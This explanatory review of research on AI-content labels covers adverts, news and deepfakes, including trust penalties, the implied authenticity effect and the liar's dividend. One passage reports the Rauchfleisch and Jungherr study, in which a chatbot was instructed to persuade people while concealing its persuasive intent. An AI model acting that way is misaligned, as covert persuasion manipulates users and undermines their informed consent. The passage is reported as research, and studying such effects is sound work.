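Clicks are an imperfect measure of trust, because people click on ads from companies they distrust and ignore ads from companies they like. A banner also has to interrupt someone who is reading something else, so a small doubt may be enough to stop them from clicking. The same doubt might hardly have changed the answers in the MediaScience study, which asked people about a video they had already watched. This could explain much of the difference between its results and those of the click studies.

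The wording of a label may explain more of it. In a small pilot study that MediaCat also describes, Anton Holmer and two co-authors interviewed people aged 18 to 30 about video ads. The interviewees trusted ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they found cheap and lazy. In *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, Le, Khan and colleagues found that people who thought an ad clearly explained AI's role also saw its production as more credible and liked the ad more.

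There is less evidence on trust in the advertiser. *Made with… AI?*, a thesis from Gothenburg, tested 269 Swedish students and found that disclosing the use of AI affected attitudes to an ad only indirectly, through the credibility of the ad's source. It tested them once, with no money at stake, so it can't show whether they would stop buying from the brand.

### Do labels cost most when authenticity matters?

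The results may conflict because a label does the most harm to ads that depend on something being real. If so, a label would hurt a beauty ad, a charity appeal or a customer's testimonial more than a car insurance ad with a talking dog.

The best evidence for this comes from Patil and Rice, whose studies found a larger penalty for handmade products and a smaller one when the ad emphasised the efficiency of machines. The polls are consistent with this, since people object most to generated humans. Tracy Adams of the Advertising Research Foundation argues in *AI Transparency Won’t Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem* that disclosure helps when it settles a doubt about who or what is shown, but that a notice saying only that "AI was used" may leave that doubt in place.

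However, Patil and Rice explain their result by effort. People who saw a label thought the advertiser had made little effort and assumed the product was poor too. People buy handmade goods for both their authenticity and the effort behind them, so the result for those goods fits either explanation, as does the reaction to Valentino. The McDonald's commercial fits the effort explanation better, because it did not depend on anyone in it being real, and viewers still complained that it was badly made.

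The shampoo test doesn't settle whether authenticity or effort matters more either. Glossy hair in a picture suggests what the shampoo will do, but much of the generated ads' appeal came from their composition and colour. To separate the two explanations, researchers could label a plain testimonial, which takes little effort but needs a real customer, and an elaborate cartoon, which takes a lot of effort but doesn't need a real person. If authenticity matters more, the label should hurt the testimonial more.

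Charity appeals would be an even better test, because a donor who gives money after seeing a hungry child probably assumes that the child exists. *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure in Cause-Related Marketing* covers a related case, companies that tie their products to a good cause. It draws on the concept of persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about how advertisers try to influence them. A label might lead readers to think about the company's motives instead of the cause. But a company can use a generated picture and still keep its promise to donate, so its customers may be more forgiving than a charity's donors.

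The authenticity explanation is plausible but only partly tested. It correctly predicts the result for handmade goods, but so does the simpler idea that people think less of an advertiser who seems to have skimped on an ad.

### What the industry asks advertisers to disclose

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the US trade body for online advertising, published a voluntary disclosure framework in January 2026 and revised it in August. Under the framework, an ad needs a label only when AI creates "a material risk that consumers will be misled" about what they see or hear (IAB, 2026). For example, a shop should label generated pictures of furniture it hasn't photographed, but a supplement company need not label a real photograph of its bottle placed in a generated kitchen. Lifelike generated people in leading roles need a label, while cartoon mascots don't.

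This is close to the distinction that viewers make, but some of the examples favor advertisers. The January version allows a hotel to use AI to remove tourists from its footage without saying so, because editors have always made such changes, but the edited footage might mislead guests who want a quiet pool. The framework also exempts a celebrity's cloned voice in an ordinary endorsement if the celebrity has agreed to it, although European Union law has no such exemption.

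The August version uses the 31.5 per cent fall in clicks as an argument against labelling everything. As quoted in MediaPost's *IAB*, it says the loss of clicks is "warranted where AI use could mislead consumers", but that a label on harmless material penalises advertisers without protecting anyone. The principle is reasonable, although the trade body has an obvious interest in it and the figure comes from one test of shampoo ads. PPC Land cites a survey in which 72 per cent of advertisers wanted industry standards for disclosure, but only 17 per cent thought every use of AI needed disclosing.

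For ads that need a label, the framework accepts either the words "AI-generated" or a small sparkle icon. Advertisers have good reason to choose the icon because it is discreet and 42 per cent of MediaScience's participants said they preferred an icon to the other labels. But the icon in that study, which may have looked different, raised awareness by only two points. An advertiser could comply with the framework and still leave about six in ten viewers unaware that the person on screen is not real.

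## Why can disclosure lower trust, and does hiding AI use pay?

People usually trust someone less after that person admits to using AI, and less still if somebody else reveals it. Many seem to think that using AI shows low effort or breaks a convention. AI use can also suggest what kind of publisher they are dealing with, so the harm from a label depends partly on who else uses labels. Hiding AI use can benefit a publisher that is unlikely to get caught, especially when most others are honest. But disclosure doesn't always lower trust, and an argument can stay just as persuasive when people notice and believe its AI label.

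### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

In the 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. The experiments covered many kinds of work, including communication, data analysis and art. The people disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and artists, and some experiments tested organisations such as investment funds.

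*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes experiments with more than 5,000 people and reports how much disclosure lowered trust in three cases. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' adverts disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Most of the experiments concerned individuals at work, so they are only indirect evidence about trust in a ministry or a newspaper.

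Trust also fell when the researchers softened the disclosure by having people say that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the result. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, although someone who volunteers the information might expect some credit for honesty. Schilke's explanation is that people do get credit for openness, but it can be smaller than the trust they lose because of what they reveal.

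Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, for example by running the work through an AI detector. This comparison is the most relevant to a publisher deciding whether to disclose AI use, but it is also the hardest to apply outside an experiment, because the use may never be exposed.

People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. People who used AI frequently also lost trust. In notes on the paper, Glessmer (2025) quotes its conclusion that people condemn others for using AI "even when doing so themselves". Readers who answered Trusting News's survey were more forgiving if they used AI every week, but they were judging real articles from outlets they had chosen to read.

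### Do other studies find the same penalty?

Several studies have found that disclosing AI use lowers trust. Luca Cian and colleagues ran two experiments on news with more than 4,000 participants and published them in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, labelling a story as AI-generated lowered trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether or not the story was true. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which people who knew a writer had used AI rated the text's quality about the same, but thought the writer was less qualified and had made less effort. Disclosure can therefore lower trust in a source without making the content less credible.

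Schilke and Reimann also replicated their own result in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Participants who learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter gave the director an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. Another experiment with the same design produced the same pattern. Neither replication is independent, and people may especially want a human to write a dismissal letter.

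Results from other teams are less uniform. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* lists penalties for news but effects in both directions for advertising, and states that all the evidence it reviews comes from American, Dutch and British samples. Some of the newsroom experiments also showed no penalty, such as those with the one-line notes that left average trust unchanged and those with notes on translated articles from familiar outlets. These experiments all involved short notices or limited uses of AI, so they narrow Schilke and Reimann's claim more than they contradict it.

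### Labels that people believe but ignore

Trusting a writer less doesn't necessarily make their argument less convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI model had written all the messages, but the researchers randomly told participants that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

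The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points, and 92 per cent of the people given a label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift in support by only 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The study could have missed a reduction of nearly a fifth in the messages' effect, but probably not one much larger. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants were a partial exception, as a message labelled as AI moved them about three points less than the same message attributed to a human.

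The researchers chose policies that few people had firm views on, and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. They also described the AI as an expert, which few newspapers or ministries would do. More importantly, readers can weigh an argument without trusting its author, but when they see a photograph of a flood they have to trust the publisher that the flood happened. This result is therefore weak evidence about labelled pictures.

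A label may also have no effect because people already know what it discloses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, which almost everyone remembered afterwards. But at least 98 per cent of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had been talking to an AI.

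A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and conceal that it was trying to persuade. The shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points, and participants found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no such loss of support among people who saw only the label. They revealed the instructions all at once, so people may have objected to the persuasion, its concealment, or both.

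### What do readers think the label means?

One explanation for the fall in trust, proposed by Altay and Gilardi, is that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human supervised the work. Telling readers that a person had checked it did not remove the penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Trusting News found that a fuller note recovered some of the lost confidence but not all of it, so the assumption of full automation probably accounts for part of the penalty.

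Readers may also think the publisher is saving money or effort. Li and Lu tested this by changing the reason given for a generated news picture. LeeYouk (2026) reports in *Unspectacular Feed* that people reacted better when the news organisation said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was cutting costs or gave only a simple disclaimer. Readers therefore care about the motive as well as the technology. Even with the privacy explanation, the organisation was trusted less than one that used a photograph. Rae's finding about effort and the similar complaints about adverts also support the idea that readers suspect publishers of saving money or effort.

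Schilke and Reimann prefer an explanation based on legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for their role. They argue that people expect certain work to come from a human, and that disclosing AI use draws attention to a breach of that expectation. According to Glessmer, they also think that following the rules earns little trust while breaking them loses a lot.

The grading experiment is good evidence for this. Students placed less trust in a teacher who used AI than in one who used a teaching assistant. An assistant also saves the teacher work, so the students can't have been objecting only to a lack of effort. They may have thought an assistant would grade more accurately, but Schilke and Reimann also report that people trust an AI doing a task alone more than a person who uses AI for the same task, which doubts about AI's accuracy would not explain.

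Schilke and Reimann's later evidence about what people mean by legitimacy is weaker. They asked 130 people about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and questioned the 76 who had concerns. Many called the practice unusual or insincere. But the researchers had just defined one form of legitimacy as being "seen as common practice" and another as doing what is right and sincere, so their answers partly repeated the question. In the warehouse experiment, people who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they measured these opinions without varying them separately, so the experiment can't show which opinion caused which.

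If disclosure lowers trust mainly by making work seem less legitimate, the penalty should shrink as using AI becomes normal. Comparing the 2022 news experiments with recent ones can't confirm this, because their tasks and labels differ. Repeating one experiment every year would give a much clearer answer.

Most experiments have not found that AI labels make readers better at telling accurate material from inaccurate material. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated posts on subjects such as food safety and heart health. An AI label made accurate posts less credible and often made false ones more credible. Cian and colleagues found that a label lowered trust in true and false news alike. Labels may make people look harder without improving their judgment. Readers in Prajod and colleagues' study checked sources more often after a disclosure, though many said they were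 only curious.

No single experiment has tested all these explanations against each other. The evidence is strongest for effort and broken expectations, which are hard to separate because people often expect effort. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that comparison matters too. They showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and described some of them as AI-written. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If people simply disliked AI writing, they should have distrusted it just as much when every host seemed to use it.

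### A label as a signal

One possible explanation for this result is that a label acts as a signal, which people use to infer something they can't see. Adena and colleagues model pictures that look AI-generated as this kind of signal, which readers take to mean that an outlet has low standards.

The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose a reader thinks 70 per cent of outlets are careful and 30 per cent are careless. Careful outlets use AI in 20 per cent of their items and careless ones in 60 per cent. The reader sees one item from an unfamiliar outlet and wonders whether the outlet is careful.

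If every outlet discloses every use, 320 out of 1,000 such items have a label, 140 from careful outlets and 180 from careless ones. The chance that a labelled item comes from a careful outlet is therefore 0.44. Of the 680 items without a label, 560 come from careful outlets, which gives a chance of 0.82.

Now suppose careful outlets disclose nine in ten of their AI uses, while careless ones disclose only two in ten. Careful outlets then publish 126 labelled items and careless ones publish 36, so a label raises the probability that an item comes from a careful outlet to 0.78. Undisclosed AI use is strong evidence that an outlet is careless, because 144 of the 158 items with undisclosed AI come from careless outlets.

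| Chance that the outlet is careful, starting from 0.70 | Every outlet discloses | Careful outlets disclose 90%, careless ones 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **The item has a label** | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| **The item has no label** | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| **Someone exposes hidden AI use** | no hidden use | 0.09 |

The same label lowers the reader's opinion of the outlet in one column and raises it in the other. Careless outlets in this example use AI three times as often as careful ones, so a label helps an outlet's reputation only if careful outlets are more than three times as likely to disclose each use. In general, a label helps when careful outlets label a larger share of their items than careless ones do. That share is *u* × *d*, where *u* is the share of items that use AI and *d* is the share of those uses that the outlet discloses.

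Careful outlets are better off when careless ones also disclose their AI use. When every outlet discloses, readers' average estimate across all items, labelled and unlabelled, is 0.75 for careful outlets and 0.59 for careless ones. When careless outlets mostly hide their AI use and nobody exposes them, both averages are about 0.70. Labelled items then look better, but readers can hardly tell the two kinds of outlet apart.

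A regular reader could learn much more. If every outlet discloses its AI use and a reader sees ten unrelated items from one outlet, two of them labelled, the probability that the outlet is careful rises above 0.98. This is because the eight unlabelled items are strong evidence in the outlet's favour and outweigh the two labels against it.

To reason like this, readers would need a rough idea of how many outlets are careful, and how often careful and careless outlets use AI and disclose it. They would also have to notice when a label is present or missing, and believe that the labels are accurate. Real readers know little of this. Newspapers rarely disclose their AI use, and readers often miss the labels that do appear. The model also assumes that careless outlets use AI more, which may be a prejudice. It is more useful for showing how a label's meaning can change than for predicting how much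 trust a particular newspaper will lose.

Publishers could give readers some of the missing information. LeeYouk's experimental social media feed shows each creator's history of disclosures next to their posts, so that a good record can count in the creator's favour. In a test with 15 viewers, people used these histories to judge trustworthiness, but those who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed.

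### What happens to pictures without a label

People who have seen AI labels on some material may take a missing label as a sign that other material is real. This implied authenticity effect could make labelling harmful, because labels on honest publishers' work would make unlabelled fakes more believable.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, half with real news photographs and half with pictures that AI had generated or altered. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures had a label. Participants said whether they thought the event in each picture had happened.

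On a scale from 0 to 1, a label made an AI picture seem about 0.09 less authentic. Seeing labels on other pictures made unlabelled ones seem about 0.02 more authentic. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs, which made people's judgements more accurate, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether these two increases differed, so it is weak evidence that labels make unlabelled AI pictures more believable.

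Even a small effect could matter if most fakes have no label. If the estimates are right, seeing about eight unlabelled fakes would cancel the gain from labelling one. This assumes the effect stays the same when labels are rarer, but people might expect less from rare labels.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports the effect in two larger experiments, with a total of 11,044 participants. Labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and labels also lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar problem with captions. According to LeeYouk's summary, people who saw labels became more likely to believe false claims next to human-made pictures. They apparently took the missing label as evidence that the claim was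 true, when at most it suggested that the picture was not AI-generated.

Explaining the system to readers may not be enough. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, research on fact-checking warnings found a similar effect on headlines without a warning, and it persisted even after researchers explained how they had assigned the warnings. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a possible remedy from the same research: marking verified items as well, so that a missing warning is no longer the only sign that something is genuine.

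### "AI-generated" or "misleading"?

A label's wording can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may deceive people. Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly associated "AI generated" with AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. An honest publisher that labelled an illustration with either of those words would therefore imply that it meant to deceive its readers.

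More strongly worded labels can also lower belief more. In an American experiment that Pawelczyk and colleagues describe, Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Warnings about harm also discouraged sharing more. But every picture in the experiment was both AI-generated and misleading, so it can't show how much the stronger label would lower belief in an honest post.

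In the German experiment, the "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels had almost identical effects. The researchers suggest that people treated both as general warnings without thinking about the difference. A simpler possibility is that the extra warning may have added little, because the text under the "Misleading" label also said that the post contained AI-generated media. To separate the effects of the two messages, researchers would need to put an AI label on accurate posts and a misleading label on deceptive posts made without AI.

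### When hiding pays

A publisher that hides its AI use avoids the loss of trust that comes with disclosure, but risks a larger loss if it is exposed. Whether hiding is worth the risk depends on how likely exposure is and how much larger that loss would be. If exposure lowers trust twice as much as disclosure, for example, hiding preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in two. Schilke and Reimann's experiments show that exposure lowers trust more than disclosure does, but they can't be used to estimate how often exposure happens.

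In the signalling example, an outlet has the most to gain from hiding its AI use when every other outlet discloses. Readers then give its unlabelled items a trust score of 0.82, compared with 0.44 if it had labelled them. Even if exposure would reduce that score to 0.09, the outlet does better by hiding unless the chance of exposure is more than about one in two. In the example where careless outlets mostly hide their AI use, labelled items score 0.78 and unlabelled items 0.68, so an outlet does better by disclosing even if nobody ever checks. Few real publishers are likely to be in that position, because most experiments find that labels lower trust.

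The risk that any single undisclosed use of AI will be exposed currently seems low, given how much undisclosed AI writing newspapers publish. Some publishers have decided they don't always need to tell readers. UVA Darden reports that Business Insider's editor-in-chief told staff they could use AI to draft stories, and that the policy did not promise to disclose this.

But the risk of exposure grows with every item. If each item has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure, a publisher that hides AI use in 100 items has a 63 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. Readers who learn about one hidden use may doubt the other 99 items. Better detectors would also let people check old articles, so a publisher can't judge the risk only by how rarely anyone gets caught today.

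Schilke and Reimann suggest either leaving disclosure voluntary or making it compulsory and enforcing the rule. An unenforced rule would be the worst arrangement for honest publishers, because they would lose trust by disclosing their AI use while competitors that broke the rule would appear not to have used AI.

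## Does institutional use of synthetic media make people doubt genuine material?

Nobody has yet shown directly that institutions' use of synthetic media makes people doubt genuine material. Experiments show that people trust the news slightly less after learning how convincing AI pictures are, and that warnings about deepfakes can make them reject real videos. Politicians can also win back some support by calling a true story fake. But hardly any of these experiments used a fake from a government, a party or a newspaper, and trust in the news was falling long before generative AI existed.

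Fakes might lower trust in the news generally, make people reject particular items that are true, or help powerful people deny real evidence. People often treat these as one claim, but any of them could be true without the others. A reader might say she trusts the news less and still believe a news photograph of a train crash. A politician who calls real evidence fake might survive a scandal only because his supporters welcome an excuse to keep backing him.

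### Do fakes lower trust in the news?

The claim about general trust comes largely from an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, which Chadwick (2020) announced in *New article*. They showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele had voiced the fake Obama in 2018 as a warning about deepfakes. Two versions, lasting four and 26 seconds, left out the part revealing that the video was fake, and the third was the full video. Participants then said whether Obama had ever called Trump by that insult.

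The shortened versions didn't fool more people than the whole film did, with 15 to 17 per cent of every group saying yes. But 35 to 37 per cent of those who saw a shortened version said they did not know, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who saw the whole film. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier levels of trust.

The estimated effect on trust was tiny, a fall of 0.015 points on a four-point scale. This figure comes from multiplying two results: seeing a shortened version made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on trust. The study randomly assigned the videos but could not randomly assign uncertainty, so some other difference between sure and unsure people could explain even this small fall. Every group also saw a deepfake, so the whole film may have raised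 trust by explaining the trick, without the shortened ones lowering it.

The Washington Post published Vaccari and Chadwick's summary of their research under the headline *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. This was much stronger than their findings, since the experiment had asked only about news on social media. Chadwick later wrote that the headline "somewhat misrepresents our findings". In the article, the researchers also predicted a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust to cynicism, and cynicism to careless sharing, but the experiment could not test this because it involved only a single viewing.

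### The Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz

A much larger experiment, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025), measured what people did as well as what they said. The researchers worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily. The newspaper invited subscribers by email, and a small share of its website visitors through a pop-up, to take a picture quiz between 25 February and 9 March 2025. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94 per cent were subscribers, and the researchers could follow the reading habits and subscriptions of about 6,000.

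Half the participants saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The other half saw similar pairs, all real, and had to say which countries they showed. The first group got 28 per cent of the answers right, barely better than guessing among the four options, while the second got 88 per cent right.

The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). Trust fell in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. The fall was 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and about 0.05 in updated results from Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026). The larger figure is probably for an index that combines all six outlets and platforms, because the fall for each one was between 0.04 and 0.07. Both estimates are small.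 Average trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, for example, fell from 2.91 to about 2.89 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

Yet people who had taken the AI quiz then read the paper slightly more and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions.

| Time since the quiz | AI group compared with the other group | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| **Days 1–5** | 1.8% more visits a day | Yes |
| **Days 6–10** | 1.4% more | No |
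| **Days 11–15** | 1.1% more | No |
| **Days 16–20** | 0.7% more | No |
| **2 months** | 0.4 points more subscribers kept | No |
| **3 months** | 0.7 points more | Yes |
| **5 months** | 1.2 points more | Yes |

Visits increased most in the first three days, by about 2.5 per cent, but the increase soon faded. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. About 4 per cent of subscribers in the comparison group had cancelled after five months, so keeping one more subscriber in every hundred reduced cancellations by almost a third.

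Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit the damage by checking its pictures. Readers trust the newspaper a little less than before, but its advantage over other sources grows, so it becomes more worth reading. In this model, fakes can both lower trust in a newspaper and increase its use.

The result may not extend far beyond newspapers like the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Most participants already paid for it and rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and light readers didn't visit more often. An outlet that people barely know or already doubt could easily lose readers instead. The Süddeutsche Zeitung also set the quiz itself, so some readers may have stayed because it had taught them something useful.

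It is also unclear how long the change in attitudes lasted. A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern or trust. The researchers ran a second trial with the newspaper in September 2025, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). According to the registry's record of changes, this trial split about 100,000 subscribers into three groups, so it should be able to detect much smaller effects.

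### Rejecting true stories along with false ones

General trust scores can't show whether people have become worse at judging what they see or just warier of everything, as readers often are when they see AI labels. Researchers therefore need to measure belief in true and false items separately. *Echoes of Doubt*, for example, tests whether lessons about generative AI help people tell genuine online news from false.

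*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) shows why trust in true and fake articles should be considered separately. Participants rated true and AI-written fake articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). South Africans gave an average rating of 3.45 across all the articles, while people from other countries gave 3.04. The people from other countries were more accurate about the fake articles but doubted more of the true ones. Their greater scepticism may explain both results, but the researchers did not vary trust themselves, and South Africans' knowledge of their own country may have helped them recognise the true stories.

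Experiments that warn people about deepfakes give better evidence of cause. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites two survey experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, in which warning voters about deepfakes made them more likely to think that real political videos were fake and did not make them better at recognising fakes.

This finding suggests that a campaign telling people they can no longer trust what they see may cause some of the doubt it warns about. But seeing a fake is different from being warned about fakes. Someone who sees a ministry's generated poster, or even a deepfake they don't recognise, has not been told to distrust videos. They might draw that lesson only after a scandal exposes a fake, and the news coverage would then serve as the warning.

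People can also doubt real pictures even when they have been given no warning. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, nearly half the British readers thought an agency photograph was AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) describes a wartime example. After US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic.

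They also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. People on the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated because the lettering on his blanket was garbled. It was the kind of misspelt English often found on cheap textiles, but his accusers had learned to treat garbled text as a sign of AI. He spent hours trying to prove he was real.

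The Minab accusations came from opponents of the Iranian government, who had reasons to reject its photograph whether or not AI existed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that politics had a similar influence in Sudan, in comments on a deepfake recording posted on X. Of the comments, 37 per cent expressed distrust of the source and 15 per cent expressed support for the person in the recording, but only 10 per cent mentioned AI. Many commenters were right to reject the recording, but they did so because it conflicted with their politics. The same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording for that reason and to accept a fake that suited them. People who comment on a political post probably hold stronger views than those who scroll past it, so the figures may exaggerate how much politics matters to everyone else.

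### The liar's dividend

A politician who calls a real scandal fake is trying to exploit this doubt. Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether this tactic works. Participants either read a report or watched a video of a real embarrassing or insensitive remark by one of four politicians. Two were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still in office or running for it.

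In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two false claims that the story was misinformation. One claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The researchers wrote both claims and afterwards told participants that the politicians had never made them. They measured support by asking participants whether they would back, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

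Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each claim raised support compared with saying nothing.

| | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| **"Hard to know what is true", February 2021** | 0.19 | No clear effect |
| **"My opponents did this", February 2021** | 0.15 | No clear effect |
| **"Hard to know what is true", November 2022** | 0.24 | No clear effect |
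| **"My opponents did this", November 2022** | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The effect was large enough to matter in an election when the scandal was reported in text. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. The claims worked on independents and even supporters of the other party, although blaming opponents worked best on the politician's own side.

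It is less clear that the claims worked by making people doubt the story. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief fell from 44 per cent to 36 per cent after the uncertainty claim and to 35 per cent after the claim that blamed opponents. In the earlier experiments, which used less precise questions, belief mostly did not change. Some people may have believed that the politician made the remark and liked seeing someone fight back against the media.

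It is also unclear whether the liar's dividend depends on modern technology. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a story misinformation raised support for a politician by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but its advantage over a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make, was too small to distinguish from chance. They acknowledge that today's liars may gain no more than earlier ones did, but suggest that even a plain denial may now work better because people expect misinformation.

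The claims did not lower trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claims than after an apology, but an apology confirms that the journalists were right, so the difference may come from the apology raising trust.

The weak results for video are reassuring, but they come from a time when few people had seen a convincing AI video. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent between the two experiments in the table, and the only clear effect on video appeared in the later one. However, that experiment took place just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties were strong, which could also explain the difference. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that the argument that video is harder to dismiss depends on people readily believing what they see. If they no longer do, a politician might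 now dismiss a video as easily as a newspaper report. However, Schiff and colleagues found in a separate experiment that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain from such a denial.

### Officials who called real footage fake

In September 2025 a video spread online of someone throwing a black bag out of an upstairs White House window. An official told Time that the person was "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance". Hours later, President Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, saying that the windows were heavily armoured and did not open (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags*, noted the irony that Trump then said people "blame AI" to cover up bad things. Kellman (2025), in *Liar's dividend*, described blaming AI as an increasingly popular way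 for politicians to avoid responsibility.

A more serious denial that month came from Venezuela and concerned 11 deaths. Trump had shared footage of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean, and Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Nanez, suggested that AI had created it. Interior minister Diosdado Cabello also said that the footage appeared to be AI-generated. Initial checks by Reuters found no evidence of manipulation, according to a report republished by Airwars, which monitors civilian deaths in conflicts. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported in *Relatives, friends confirm identities of Venezuelan men killed in US strike* that relatives and neighbours had told journalists that 11 men from their area had died.

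About a week after the strike, Cabello spoke of the deaths as real. "They openly confessed to killing 11 people," he said on state television, according to Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*. By then he disputed only whether the dead had belonged to a gang. The contradiction shows how easily an official can drop such a denial once the footage becomes useful. Neither case shows that anyone believed the denials.

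This kind of doubt can also hurt governments. In Gabon in 2019, suspicion that a video of the president was fake contributed to a failed military coup, years before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence. Forensic analysts never found any sign of manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves*. In March 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had to publish a video to counter rumours of his death. The Citizen Lab, a research group, had linked AI-generated videos aimed at Iranians to an Israeli-backed campaign. The group's Alberto Fittarelli said that Netanyahu's difficulty "shows that the risk cuts both ways" (*Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video*, 2026).

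### How much of this is the institutions' doing?

Long-term surveys can't settle this question. In Gallup's American polls, the share of people with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 32 per cent in 2016, before generative AI could have had any effect. In Schiff and colleagues' comparison groups, between 23 and 33 per cent of people trusted the media in 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone had used an AI image generator. The Reuters Institute's average trust figure across dozens of countries stayed at 40 per cent each year from 2023 to 2025, as synthetic media was becoming common. Synthetic media could still be having a harmful effect while average trust stays stable, but the averages show no sign of it.

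Comparing countries would not help much either. Governments that post a lot of synthetic media may also attack journalists or run bitterly divided countries, and any of these could lower trust.

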